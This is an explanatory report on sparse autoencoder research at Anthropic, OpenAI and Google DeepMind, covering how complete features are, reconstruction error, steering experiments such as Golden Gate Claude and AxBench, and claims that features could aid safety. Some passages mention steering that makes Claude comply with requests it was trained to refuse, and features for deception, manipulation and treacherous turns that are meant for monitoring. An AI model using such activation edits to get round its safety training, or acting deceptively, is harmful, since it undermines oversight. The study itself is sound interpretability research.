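The team also tested how complete the SAEs were. They gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recorded the five features most active on its last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation picked out the concept specifically. The explanation "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" was barely specific enough to count, while "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" was too general.

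Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, and could name dozens of individual streets in many areas. But in the largest SAE, the team found features for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs.

Whether a concept had its own feature depended heavily on how often it appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, using 100 to 200 names of each kind. In all three SAEs and all four categories, a concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The largest SAE had 11.7 million live features, so it had about an even chance of having a feature for a word that appeared slightly less than once in 11.7 million tokens.

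By the team's rule, an SAE would need about a billion live features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. That is about 85 times as many as the largest SAE had. The compute for training an SAE is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. If the training text also has to grow in proportion to the number of features, as the team thought it might, 85 times as many features would take more than 7,000 times the compute. This rough estimate covers one layer and assumes that the share of dead features would not rise.

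Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features, even in the layer they studied. They said that covering every layer would take an untenable amount of compute and that the field needed much more efficient algorithms.

Combinations of other features in the SAE may still capture something about the 13 or so boroughs that lack their own. The team gives the example of a model with one feature for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state", which together identify New York City without a feature for the city itself. But a person looking up "Lewisham" in the list of features might not find it, which is a serious fault in a map of concepts.

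### Features that miss their own concept

A feature named for a concept can also fail to respond to most examples of that concept. A feature's specificity is the probability that the concept is present when the feature is active, and its sensitivity is the probability that the feature is active when the concept is present. If 1,000 passages in a collection discuss brain science, and a feature is active on just 100 of them and nowhere else, its specificity is 100% and its sensitivity is 10%. Someone who reads only the passages that activate the feature will see no sign that it misses the other 900.

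The scores from Claude 3 Opus measured specificity. The May 2024 paper had only a basic check of sensitivity, in which the Golden Gate Bridge feature was strongly active on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. Anthropic's July 2024 test on 160,000 passages was a more serious attempt to measure sensitivity.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each 128-token passage from 0 to 10 for its relevance to the four example concepts. Too few passages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature, which left three. The researchers used a generous rule, counting a feature as responding if it was active on even one token in a passage. Even so, Anthropic found that the three features did not respond to most of the relevant passages, including many that were highly relevant. The brain science feature was inactive throughout a passage on how nerve fibres regrow after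 injury, which Claude had rated 10. The tourist attractions feature did not respond to a passage about Angkor Wat, rated 9.

The researchers then ranked all the features by how many of the passages rated 9 or 10 they responded to. The three features came somewhere in the top 0.1% to 10%, and 0.1% of even the smallest SAE is about 1,000 features. The features that responded to the most passages often had a different meaning. For brain science, the leading feature seemed to represent experimental methods in studies of people. For transit, the researchers could not work out what the leading feature meant. Tourist attractions was the only concept for which they found a feature that was both closely related and active on every passage rated 9 or above. That feature responded to the history of tourist attractions.

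Some of the gaps seemed to come from features sharing a broad topic. Where the brain science feature was inactive, the researchers found another that responded to words very close to "brain". They argued that a faithful SAE should account for every clear example of a concept through some combination of interpretable features, but they were "unable to fully do that here". Anthropic asked readers to treat these preliminary results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

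Other features had the same problem. In August 2024, members of the team reported that a feature was often active on only one of two prompts that fit its description equally well. For instance, a "flower" feature might respond to a description of one kind of flower and not another. Anthropic concluded that either the features did not match human concepts precisely or the descriptions were too loose.

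Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a way to distinguish between these two explanations without writing a description of the feature. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, had it write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. If a feature responds only to a narrow part of brain science, the new passages should cover that same part and activate the feature.

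Tian and colleagues studied a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features. Of 1,347 features with very high interpretability scores, most responded to more than half of the new passages, but 82, or about 6%, responded to half or fewer, and 23 of those responded to a fifth or fewer. To check that the new passages were a fair test, people compared 62 that had failed to activate the feature with the originals, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for passages that did activate the feature.

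The two studies used different models, so a direct comparison is risky. Still, Tian and colleagues' results suggest that much of the problem in Anthropic's test lay in the names. A feature can respond reliably to something narrower than "brain sciences", and a researcher who gives it that name will overestimate what it covers. Tian and colleagues' 6% figure may be too low for SAEs in general, because they had to leave out rare features and those that failed on shortened versions of their own examples. In the widest SAEs, these exclusions removed 79% of the features.

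Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider, in the Gemma Scope SAEs and across seven SAE designs. This is a problem for completing the map with a larger SAE, which will have features for more concepts, but those features will on average respond less reliably to the kind of text they represent.

### The "dark matter" of neural networks

In "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", another of the July 2024 notes, Olah considered what the SAEs had missed. The SAE with 13 million features had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but none for the small coffee shops and street intersections that Claude could also answer questions about. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, and probably more. A hundred times 13 million is 1.3 billion.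 Olah also said in the *New York Times* report, which Deccan Herald ran as *AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious*, that the largest models probably contain billions of features. Amodei's 2025 essay suggests a billion or more even in a small model.

The comparison is to matter that astronomers cannot see directly but whose effects they can observe. Olah likened SAEs to a telescope that first shows the brightest stars, meaning the most common concepts, and then fainter ones as it improves. The rarest features might be the vast majority, though each would matter less because it is seldom active. Olah thought that features rarer than some threshold might be effectively impossible to find without a large gain in efficiency.

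The estimate depends on Claude having a separate feature for each coffee shop. Claude might instead identify a shop by combining features for its street, its type of business and so on, as with New York City in the earlier example. Claude's knowledge of a place doesn't prove that it has a dedicated feature for that place, so the figure of a billion is a reasonable guess with little direct evidence.

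Olah's picture also suggests that whatever an SAE leaves out consists of more features, which a big enough SAE would find. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested something close to this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* by studying the reconstruction error of published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

They first asked whether a linear formula could predict the error from the original activations. Errors caused by missing features should be at least partly predictable this way. Suppose an SAE has no feature for Lewisham, and the Lewisham direction is at right angles to all the others. Then the SAE's error will include exactly the part of the activations that lies along that direction, which a linear formula can calculate.

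Engels and colleagues fitted their formulas to 150,000 lists of activations and tested them on about 97,000 others. Depending on the SAE, the formulas predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error. They usually predicted the error's size alone better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variation. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the predictable part of the error shrank as the SAEs grew. The rest, which the formulas could not predict, stayed roughly the same size, provided the number of active features per token stayed about the same. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part separately, the one trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed it less accurately and produced features that were harder to interpret. This suggests that the unpredictable part contains fewer undiscovered features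 of the ordinary kind. Both parts made the language model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to their size.

If these trends continue, making an SAE larger will find more concepts but always leave part of the activations unexplained. That part did shrink when more features could be active at once, but this makes each token harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues also reduced it by using the outputs of SAEs from earlier layers, while choosing feature strengths more carefully for each token helped only slightly.

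No one has published figures for the same split in Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic kept the model private and did not disclose its size, so outside researchers could not repeat the experiment on it. The SAEs' reconstructions missed up to 35% of the variance in the model's middle layer, and it is not known how much of that is rare concepts, such as coffee shops, and how much is something an SAE cannot represent as a short list of features. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged in the abstract for a version of the paper posted in May 2026 that their set of features was incomplete and that they lacked "rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations".

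## How OpenAI and Google DeepMind presented their results

OpenAI published its GPT-4 study on 6 June 2024, sixteen days after Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, and announced it more cautiously. OpenAI began by saying that "we currently don't understand" how to make sense of the activity inside language models, and defined features as patterns "that we hope are human interpretable". It also hedged in the subtitle, which promised "16 million oft-interpretable patterns".

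The announcement and the paper mostly agree, but they differ on the size of the SAEs. OpenAI wrote that its methods let it scale SAEs to "tens of millions of features", but the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained had 16 million.

### Keeping only the strongest features

The main technical change was the top-k rule, which replaces the L1 penalty. If the encoder's scores for five features are 3.0, 0.4, 2.1, −0.2 and 0.3, and k is 2, the result is 3.0, 0, 2.1, 0, 0. The loss is then just the reconstruction error:

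z = TopK(E(x − b))

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

A top-k SAE lets researchers choose the number of active features directly, instead of adjusting λ and seeing how many they get. It should also end shrinkage, because nothing penalizes strong features any more. To check, Gao and colleagues kept the same features active and searched for the strengths that would give the best reconstruction. On average, these were higher than the strengths the SAE had produced when it was trained with an L1 penalty, as expected from shrinkage, but not when it was a top-k SAE. Top-k also gives every token exactly k features, however simple or complicated the text is, which the team thought was probably not ideal.

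OpenAI's researchers also reduced the share of dead features, which reached 90% in some experiments without countermeasures. They initialized each feature's encoder weights to match its decoder direction and gave dead features the extra training task of rebuilding what the active features had missed. Only 7% of the features in the GPT-4 SAE were dead, leaving about 15 million live ones, more than the 11.7 million in Anthropic's nominally larger SAE.

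### How the error fell as the SAEs grew

OpenAI described the scaling as "smooth and predictable". Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, and fitted a formula for the error that remained. One part of the formula shrinks as the number of features, n, grows. The other part depends only on k, so adding features does not reduce it. For k = 32, their fitted values give roughly:

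share of variance unexplained = 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

With 16 million features, the error is about 30%, and with a billion it would still be about 25%. Raising k from 32 to 128 reduces the error more than that sixtyfold increase in size does, to about 23% at 16 million features, but a person then has four times as many active features to interpret for each token.

The figure for a billion features is an extrapolation. The figure for 16 million is also an estimate, because OpenAI did not have the compute to finish training its largest SAE. The 20% floor can't hold at every size, since a large enough SAE could reconstruct any activations, so the team had not expected to find a floor. Their best guess was that part of the activations has little structure and may be plain noise. Engels and colleagues later found something similar in open models, where part of the error stayed roughly constant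 as SAEs grew.

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might take "billions or trillions of features", but it did not mention the floor. This could leave readers thinking that sparse autoencoders only needed to be larger.

### GPT-4 at a tenth of the compute

In the study's best-known result, Gao and colleagues estimated that GPT-4, when run on the SAE's reconstruction of its activations, predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

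Earlier researchers had usually reported a more flattering measure, which compared the increase in loss caused by the SAE with the increase caused by setting all the activations to zero. Google DeepMind gave a typical example in April 2024, for an SAE trained on GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. The SAE raised the model's loss from 2.88 to 3.06, while zeroing the activations raised it above 10. If we take 10 as the worst case, the SAE avoided 6.94 points of a possible 7.12-point increase, or about 97.5%. But a rise of 0.18 means that the model gives the correct next token about 16% less probability on average (geometric mean), which is a lot for a change that is supposed to preserve the information the model uses.

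On this older measure, OpenAI's SAE scored 98.2%. Gao and colleagues reported that figure in a footnote and explained that it is misleading because wiping out the residual stream does so much harm that even a poor SAE looks good by comparison. In its announcement, OpenAI used the less flattering figure, describing performance equivalent to that of a model trained with "roughly 10x less compute".

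So the SAE was far from a complete account of GPT-4, even at that one layer. Language models improve slowly as compute increases, so a fairly small loss of accuracy can cancel out most of the training, and the figure does not mean that the SAE had found a tenth of GPT-4's concepts. The test also doesn't separate damage caused by missing concepts from damage caused by wrong strengths or by something that no list of features could express. It measures only prediction, so an SAE could pass it perfectly with features that nobody understands.

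### How good the features were

To deal with that last problem, Gao and colleagues proposed several other tests and ran most of them on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019.

In one test, the team checked whether the SAE had found concepts that it should have. They collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a person is alive, and looked for the single feature that best predicted each answer. Features did better than individual channels of the residual stream, which are single numbers in the list of activations. This held for GPT-4 as well, and the scores improved during training even though the SAE never saw the labels. However, a single channel is a weak baseline because, like a neuron, it can be involved in many concepts at once. An ordinary linear probe would be a stronger one, since it can use every channel.

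Gao and colleagues also tested how precisely a description fits its feature. In earlier work, a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" got a high score for an explanation that covered every use of "stop", because the explanation included all the real activations and its false positives barely lowered the score. Gao and colleagues wanted to count both false positives and missed activations, but using GPT-4 as the judge was too expensive. They instead used a program that describes each feature by short patterns of text. For one feature, 97% of the pattern's matches were real activations, and the pattern matched 56% of all activations. For another, the figures were 6% and 5%.

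They then replaced the SAE's feature strengths with the ones these patterns predicted, and ran GPT-2 small on the result. This preserved more of the model's performance than explaining only pairs of adjacent tokens. That is a weak baseline, but the patterns could express only very simple ideas, so better explanations might do much better.

The effects of features on the output were more encouraging. Switching off one feature in GPT-2 small affected the equivalent of 10% to 14% of the vocabulary over the next tokens, compared with 60% for a residual stream channel. We would expect a narrow effect if a feature stands for something specific.

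Gao and colleagues wrote that a large fraction of the random activations they looked at, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic". They also trained the SAEs on passages of only 64 tokens, which they thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

OpenAI shared the main warning publicly. It wrote under the heading "Limitations" that many features activated with no clear pattern, or on text unrelated to the concept they usually seemed to encode, and that it had no good way to check interpretations. It added that finding features at one place in a model doesn't explain how the model computes or uses them. It did not quantify "oft-interpretable".

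OpenAI hoped that features would help it monitor and steer its models in the short term, and planned to test this on its frontier models. Its paper had only anecdotal evidence for steering, from GPT-2 small. When the team set a profanity feature to a negative value, the model produced significantly less profanity, though it could still copy swear words from the prompt.

### What Google DeepMind wanted from SAEs

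Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its plans in an informal progress update in April 2024. The team's two main goals were to do more basic science on SAEs and to scale them to larger models. It expected to be wrong about some of its results. In the full version of the update, the team said it was uncertain how useful SAE research would be for AI safety, and that mechanistic interpretability was "not currently very useful for downstream applications on models".

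The DeepMind team tested SAEs against steering vectors partly in response to this doubt. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change what it writes. To make GPT-2 XL write angrily, earlier researchers had subtracted its activations on "Calm" from those on "Anger" and added the difference to its activations on a new prompt. The DeepMind team found an SAE feature for anger and added that instead. They compared how often the model used angry words and how much each method damaged its predictions, and the feature did better overall.

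A steering vector for weddings gave mixed results. Adding only the features that looked relevant worked notably worse than the original vector, but removing clearly irrelevant features, such as ones for blank spaces, worked better. The team called this one of the first successes for SAEs in controlling language models. The test did compare SAEs with another method, but it covered only two topics in one old model.

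### What was in Gemma Scope

By July, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind had announced SAEs for every layer of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Anthropic and OpenAI had each published results for a single layer of a private model.

Each layer had separate SAEs for the output of the attention heads, the output of the layer's neurons, and the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues also trained SAEs on three layers of the larger Gemma 2 27B and three layers of a version of the 9B model that Google had trained to follow instructions. Most SAEs had between about 16,000 and 131,000 features, and the largest had about a million. The main release had more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different numbers of active features. Training them took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B.

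Google DeepMind's announcement gave a total of more than 30 million features, spread over hundreds of SAEs with an average of about 75,000 each. The same concept can appear in many of these SAEs, and the team warned in the sentence giving the total that "many features likely overlap". The total is therefore not comparable to the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest SAE, which are all in one dictionary.

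The SAEs used a new encoder rule called JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold. Suppose a feature's score is 1 when its concept is present, but interference from other concepts can push it to 0.3 when the concept is absent. A ReLU would keep the 0.3 as a false alarm. Subtracting 0.3 from every score would remove the false alarm but also cut the correct score to 0.7. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.4 sets the 0.3 to zero and leaves the 1 unchanged.

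The penalty in the loss is λ multiplied by the number of active features, so a strong feature adds no more to the penalty than a weak one. This makes training harder because moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing on a given token, so the usual training method gives no indication of which way to move it. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, solved this by using the scores very close to the threshold to estimate how the average loss would change if the threshold moved.

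In the announcement, the team described JumpReLU as "significantly reducing error" compared with the original SAE design. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found its reconstructions "at least as good as, and often slightly better than" those of OpenAI's top-k SAEs, which were themselves an improvement on the original. However, human raters found little difference in how easy the features were to understand between JumpReLU, top-k and a third recent design.

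### The microscope and its uses

Google DeepMind told the public that researchers use SAEs as "a kind of 'microscope'" to see inside a language model. The features an SAE finds change with its size and even with its random starting weights, though the comparison suggests that they were already there. Further down, the team wrote more carefully that researchers "hope" an SAE will find the features the model actually uses. The paper lists whether SAEs find a model's "true" concepts as an open problem.

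The announcement also named some hoped-for uses, including better safeguards against hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), and deception by autonomous AI agents. The paper's experiments measured how well the SAEs reconstructed activations, how much they damaged the models' predictions, and how interpretable their features were, but did not test any safeguards. SAEs trained on the basic 9B model worked almost as well on the instruction-following version, which was practically useful because researchers might not need to train new ones for every chatbot.

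In the Gemma Scope paper, Lieberum and colleagues called SAEs "still an immature technique" and said there was no agreed way to measure their quality. But the announcement had no section on limitations, and Google's product team called Gemma Scope "groundbreaking" in *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*.

### The three laboratories compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
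| Main public wording | "first ever detailed look inside" a production model | "16 million oft-interpretable patterns" | "a kind of 'microscope'" |
| Limits in the announcement | Mostly in the closing paragraphs | In a section of their own | Scattered hedges |
| Limits in the paper | Introduction and a long limitations section | Limitations section near the end | Introduction and a list of open problems |
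| Baseline for judging features | Single neurons | Single residual stream channels | None apart from other SAEs |

OpenAI's announcement was the most candid. OpenAI stated in the first sentence that researchers did not understand these models, and it reported the most damaging number in the study midway through. Anthropic made the largest claim in the first paragraph of its announcement, well before it discussed the limits. In the introduction to their paper, Templeton and colleagues had called the research "very preliminary" and warned against reading too much into the mere existence of a feature. Google DeepMind gave the fewest warnings, but it was announcing a tool and claimed few discoveries that needed them. Its readers were more likely to overestimate how close the practical uses were.

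None of the three announcements compared SAEs with a method that does the same job using less compute, such as a linear probe or a steering vector. Lieberum and colleagues asked for such tests in their list of open problems, under a heading about improving performance on real-world tasks "compared to fair baselines". The same team reported negative results on such tasks in 2025 and made SAE research a lower priority.

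## The claim that features can be turned up and down to control a model

Anthropic reported in its May 2024 announcement that its researchers could amplify or suppress Claude's features and that Claude's answers changed accordingly. The answers might not have changed, since a feature could be active on every mention of a bridge and still have no effect on what the model writes.

### How steering works

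Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet in four steps, which they applied to every token of every input:

1. Run the model as far as its middle layer and take the activations, x.
2. Pass x through the SAE to get the reconstruction, x̂, and subtract it from x to get the error, x − x̂.
3. Fix the strength of one feature at a chosen value, a, and decode again.
4. Add the error back, substitute the result for x, and run the remaining layers.

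Changing one strength changes only one term of the decoder's sum. If the chosen feature has direction d and would normally have had strength z, the new activations are:

x′ = x + (a − z)d

Suppose the activations for some token are just two numbers, (0.3, 2.1), and the Golden Gate Bridge feature has the direction (1, 0). The feature is inactive on this token, and its highest strength in the training text was 4. Clamping it to ten times that maximum means setting its strength, a, to 40, so the later layers receive (40.3, 2.1). Researchers can also set the strength to a negative number, which pushes the activations the opposite way.

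The error and the other features cancel out of the equation, so an SAE that misses a third of the variance steers exactly as well as a perfect one with the same d and z. A successful demonstration is therefore no evidence that the rest of the SAE is any good. Steering with a feature is also much like using a steering vector, except that the direction comes from an SAE.

### Golden Gate Claude

Claude normally answers that it has no physical form when asked about it. It answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge when the feature for the bridge was set to ten times its maximum activation.

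Later that week, Anthropic let the public talk to a steered version of the model for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, this version would suggest spending $10 on the bridge toll and would write a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) reported in his own *Golden Gate Claude* that when he asked it to name a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", to suit the bird's "striking orange color".

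Anthropic called this "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations, as distinct from telling Claude to play a part or training it on more data. The description fits the edit, which moved the activations along a single direction at a single layer. The effect was much less precise, since the bridge came up in answers to most questions, relevant or not.

Steering had more specific effects in some of the paper's other examples. When Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a correct program and turned up the feature for errors in code, Claude invented an error message. When they gave it a faulty program and set the same feature to a large negative value, Claude predicted the output the program would have produced without the fault. With a small addition to the prompt, it also rewrote the code correctly, though this depended on the prompt's exact details. Steering could also make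 Claude comply with some requests it had been trained to refuse.

### Whether the model uses the features this way

From these results, Anthropic concluded in its announcement that the features were "likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world and uses those representations. The experiments show that the features can influence the output, because clamping the bridge feature would have changed nothing if the later layers did not use its direction. It is harder to infer from them how Claude uses the feature when nobody is steering it.

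One difficulty is choosing how far to turn a feature up or down. Templeton and colleagues found that interesting results usually required strengths outside the range they had observed in the training text. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the observed maximum. At about 100 times the maximum, the model tended to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

Pushing the activations a long way can produce the intended behavior even if the SAE has the direction wrong. Suppose Claude's own direction for the bridge is at 60 degrees to the SAE's. Moving the activations 10 units along the SAE's direction moves them 5 units along Claude's (the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5), which may be enough to make it talk about bridges. It also moves them about 8.7 units at right angles to Claude's direction, with unknown effects. So the demonstration would look much the same whether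 the feature matched Claude's own direction or only roughly approximated it.

Templeton and colleagues suspected they needed such large values because they changed only one feature, whereas a real mention of the bridge would activate several related ones. If so, turning up several features together should work better. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to reproduce the demonstration with the open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found only marginal benefits from doing this. This result gives the explanation little support, but it isn't conclusive because it covers only one concept in a much smaller model.

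A better test of whether a model normally uses a feature is to let the feature become active naturally and then switch it off. Templeton and colleagues did this with a question about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, measuring how much each feature contributed to Claude's preference for the correct answer, Sacramento, over Albany. The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and Bryant's team, the Los Angeles Lakers. When the researchers asked for the team's biggest rival instead, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as we would expect if Claude had been using them to work out the state.

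This is much better evidence for Anthropic's conclusion than the bridge demonstration, because it involves no artificial strengths. But Templeton and colleagues called the example somewhat cherry-picked. For some other prompts, the features with the largest effects represented only the input or the output, with no interesting steps in between.

The same experiment showed that how strongly a feature activates is a poor guide to its importance. The Lakers feature was the 70th most active on the prompt, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. Across this prompt and one other, the correlation between a feature's activation strength and the effect of switching it off was 0.12. A name based on a feature's strongest activations may therefore give little information about the feature's effect on the output.

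Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that, beyond a small comparison in an appendix, they hadn't "rigorously evaluated" their features "against other steering methods". They wanted to know whether features had the effects their names suggested, not to steer the model as well as possible. That is a reasonable aim for an interpretability paper, but the paper left the claim about control largely untested.

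### Anthropic's test on social bias

Anthropic tested the claim more systematically that October in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, at nine strengths between −20 and 20. They measured the effects with multiple-choice tests of general and medical knowledge, social bias, and opinions on abortion and immigration.

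The model's scores on the knowledge tests held up fairly well for all 29 features at settings between −5 and 5. Outside that range the scores fell sharply, sometimes until the model was unusable. The study used the procedure from the May paper, so if its units are the same, the tenfold setting in the bridge example was twice the upper limit of the useful range.

Within the useful range, steering often had the expected effect. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, and turning up a feature for left-wing ideologies reduced those answers by 47%. The most promising feature represented multiple perspectives and balance. Raising it from 0 to 5 cut the measured age bias by 17% and the overall bias score by about 3%, without lowering the model's accuracy on the bias test.

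The side effects were harder to predict. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. A feature for awareness of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%.

An example in the May paper helps to explain why turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias can make a model seem more biased. Researchers asked Claude to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) shows that, without steering, Claude used "she" in some completions and "he" in others. With the feature turned up, it favoured female pronouns and discussed the fact that most nurses had historically been women. The feature had made Claude focus more on gender, which can look like bias on a test.

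Anthropic's researchers had identified features by the contexts that activate them, and the company drew the general lesson that a feature's effects on behaviour need not match those contexts. It concluded that steering "may not yet be a reliable way" to make targeted changes. In a limited comparison, changing the prompt gave results about as strong and as specific as steering did.

The study covered 29 features out of millions, and its measurements were noisy because the researchers estimated each answer from only ten samples. They steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered, which may have caused some of the side effects. Still, Anthropic had chosen these features because they seemed relevant to the tests, so randomly selected features would probably have done worse.

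In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues found a similar drawback when they used an SAE feature to make a model refuse more unsafe requests. The model did refuse more of them, but the higher they clamped the feature, the worse it did on tests of factual recall and reasoning. They found no refusals among its answers to those tests, so excessive caution does not explain the drop.

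### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made the comparison that the 2024 paper lacked. They took 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models and tried to make the models include each one in their answers. The concepts were the labels of Gemma Scope features on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAEs. This should have favoured the SAEs, since each concept had a feature that supposedly represented it.

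Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any rating is zero, so a fluent answer about a bridge scores zero if it ignores the question. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that did best on five instructions, and scored it on another five.

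| Method | How it steers the model | Average score out of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Adds an instruction, written by a language model, to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra weights on examples of the concept | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Adds a direction trained both to detect and to produce the concept | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Adds the average difference between activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
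| SAE | Adds the direction of the labelled feature | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Adds the direction of a classifier trained to detect the concept | 0.098 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as the SAEs. Its score also rose with model size, from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger, while the SAEs stayed at about 0.17 on both. Prompting seems to work much better than editing activations for getting a model to talk about something.

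The SAEs did less badly against other methods that edit activations. In direct comparisons on the same concept, difference in means beat the SAE only 58.7% of the time, counting ties as half a win, and the SAE beat the linear probe. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues had developed themselves, was far ahead of both difference in means and the SAE. It also steers with a single direction, and training it cost less than a cent per concept. The SAEs' low scores therefore show that these SAE directions were poor for control, not that single directions are useless for it.

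Wu and colleagues partly blamed the labels, which Neuronpedia had generated automatically and which tended to describe individual words and miss more abstract meanings. So the team instead used labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept. The average detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. As in Anthropic's study, knowing when a feature is active was not enough to predict what turning it up would do.

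They also tried Anthropic's method of clamping, which scored only 0.088, about half the score for adding the direction. This is puzzling, because the two methods should be identical wherever the feature is inactive (z is zero in the equation above). The scores may differ because the paper's formula subtracts the encoder's raw score without first setting weak and negative scores to zero. If the team's code did the same, it did not quite use Anthropic's method, and the result is weak evidence about Golden Gate Claude.

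### Choosing better features

In 2025, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov argued that SAEs are good for steering if researchers choose features by their effect on the model's output, rather than by what activates them. They proposed an "output score" to help find such features.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used this score in *Steering LLMs?*, a direct reply to AxBench. They labelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they looked for the tag that best matched the posts in which the feature was often active. They then discarded rare tags and any features with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches.

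On the larger Gemma model, features chosen this way scored close to the 0.6 or so that AxBench reported for LoRA. Random features with their Neuronpedia labels scored about as badly as in AxBench. Prompting also did better with the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler, and still scored higher than the SAEs.

The output score made only a modest difference. Most of the improvement came from matching features to tags, which is surprising because choosing features by how well they detected a concept hadn't helped in AxBench. One likely reason is that Jørgensen and Hansen could discard any feature without a good match, while Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept on their list. The new features steered better than random ones when both kept their old Neuronpedia labels, so the improvement did not come only from better labels.

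The two studies are compatible, because a carefully chosen feature can steer a model fairly well even though a typical feature with an automatic label steers badly. But someone who wants to control a model usually wants a particular behaviour, and the SAE may have no good feature for it. The new method also needs labelled data, and not needing it was one of the main advantages of SAEs over simpler tools.

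Even responses that score well on this benchmark can be strange. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model with its alcohol feature turned up answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which earned 1.5 out of 2. The judge was also sometimes unreliable. With a feature labelled "training" turned up, the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, and the judge gave it zero on whether it included the concept. Mistakes like this could make steering look worse than it is.

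The success also did not carry over to every model. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a published set of SAEs. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* steered the same model more successfully than they did, and better than AxBench would suggest, but a plain instruction in the system prompt (the text a model receives before a conversation) still worked better.

Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering as a form of "controlled damage" to a model, which makes steering less useful in products. They find it more useful for checking a feature's label, since a label based only on what activates the feature may reflect the quirks of one dataset. Templeton and colleagues had originally used steering for a similar purpose.

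## The claim that features would make models safer

Anthropic's main reason for studying features was safety. In its May 2024 announcement, it suggested that developers might one day use features to monitor a model for dangerous behaviour such as deceiving its user, to make the model less biased, or to remove some dangerous subjects from it entirely. It also suggested that features might provide a "test set for safety", a way to find problems that remain after training has removed every visible sign of them.

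The company worded all of these as possibilities, and it ended by saying it still had to show that the features could improve safety. Templeton and colleagues were blunter in the paper, writing that their work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety" and claiming only that many seemed plausibly useful. So the dispute that followed was about whether the demonstrations gave much reason to expect safety benefits, and whether Anthropic had encouraged people to think they did, rather than about whether Claude had become safer.

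### Features for lying, flattery and weapons

The team usually searched for these features by giving Claude a prompt about a topic and looking at which features were most active. They found features for security flaws in code, racist and sexist content, flattery, scam emails, and biological weapons. They also found features for secrecy, manipulation, biding one's time, and treacherous turns, in which someone cooperates until they are strong enough to stop.

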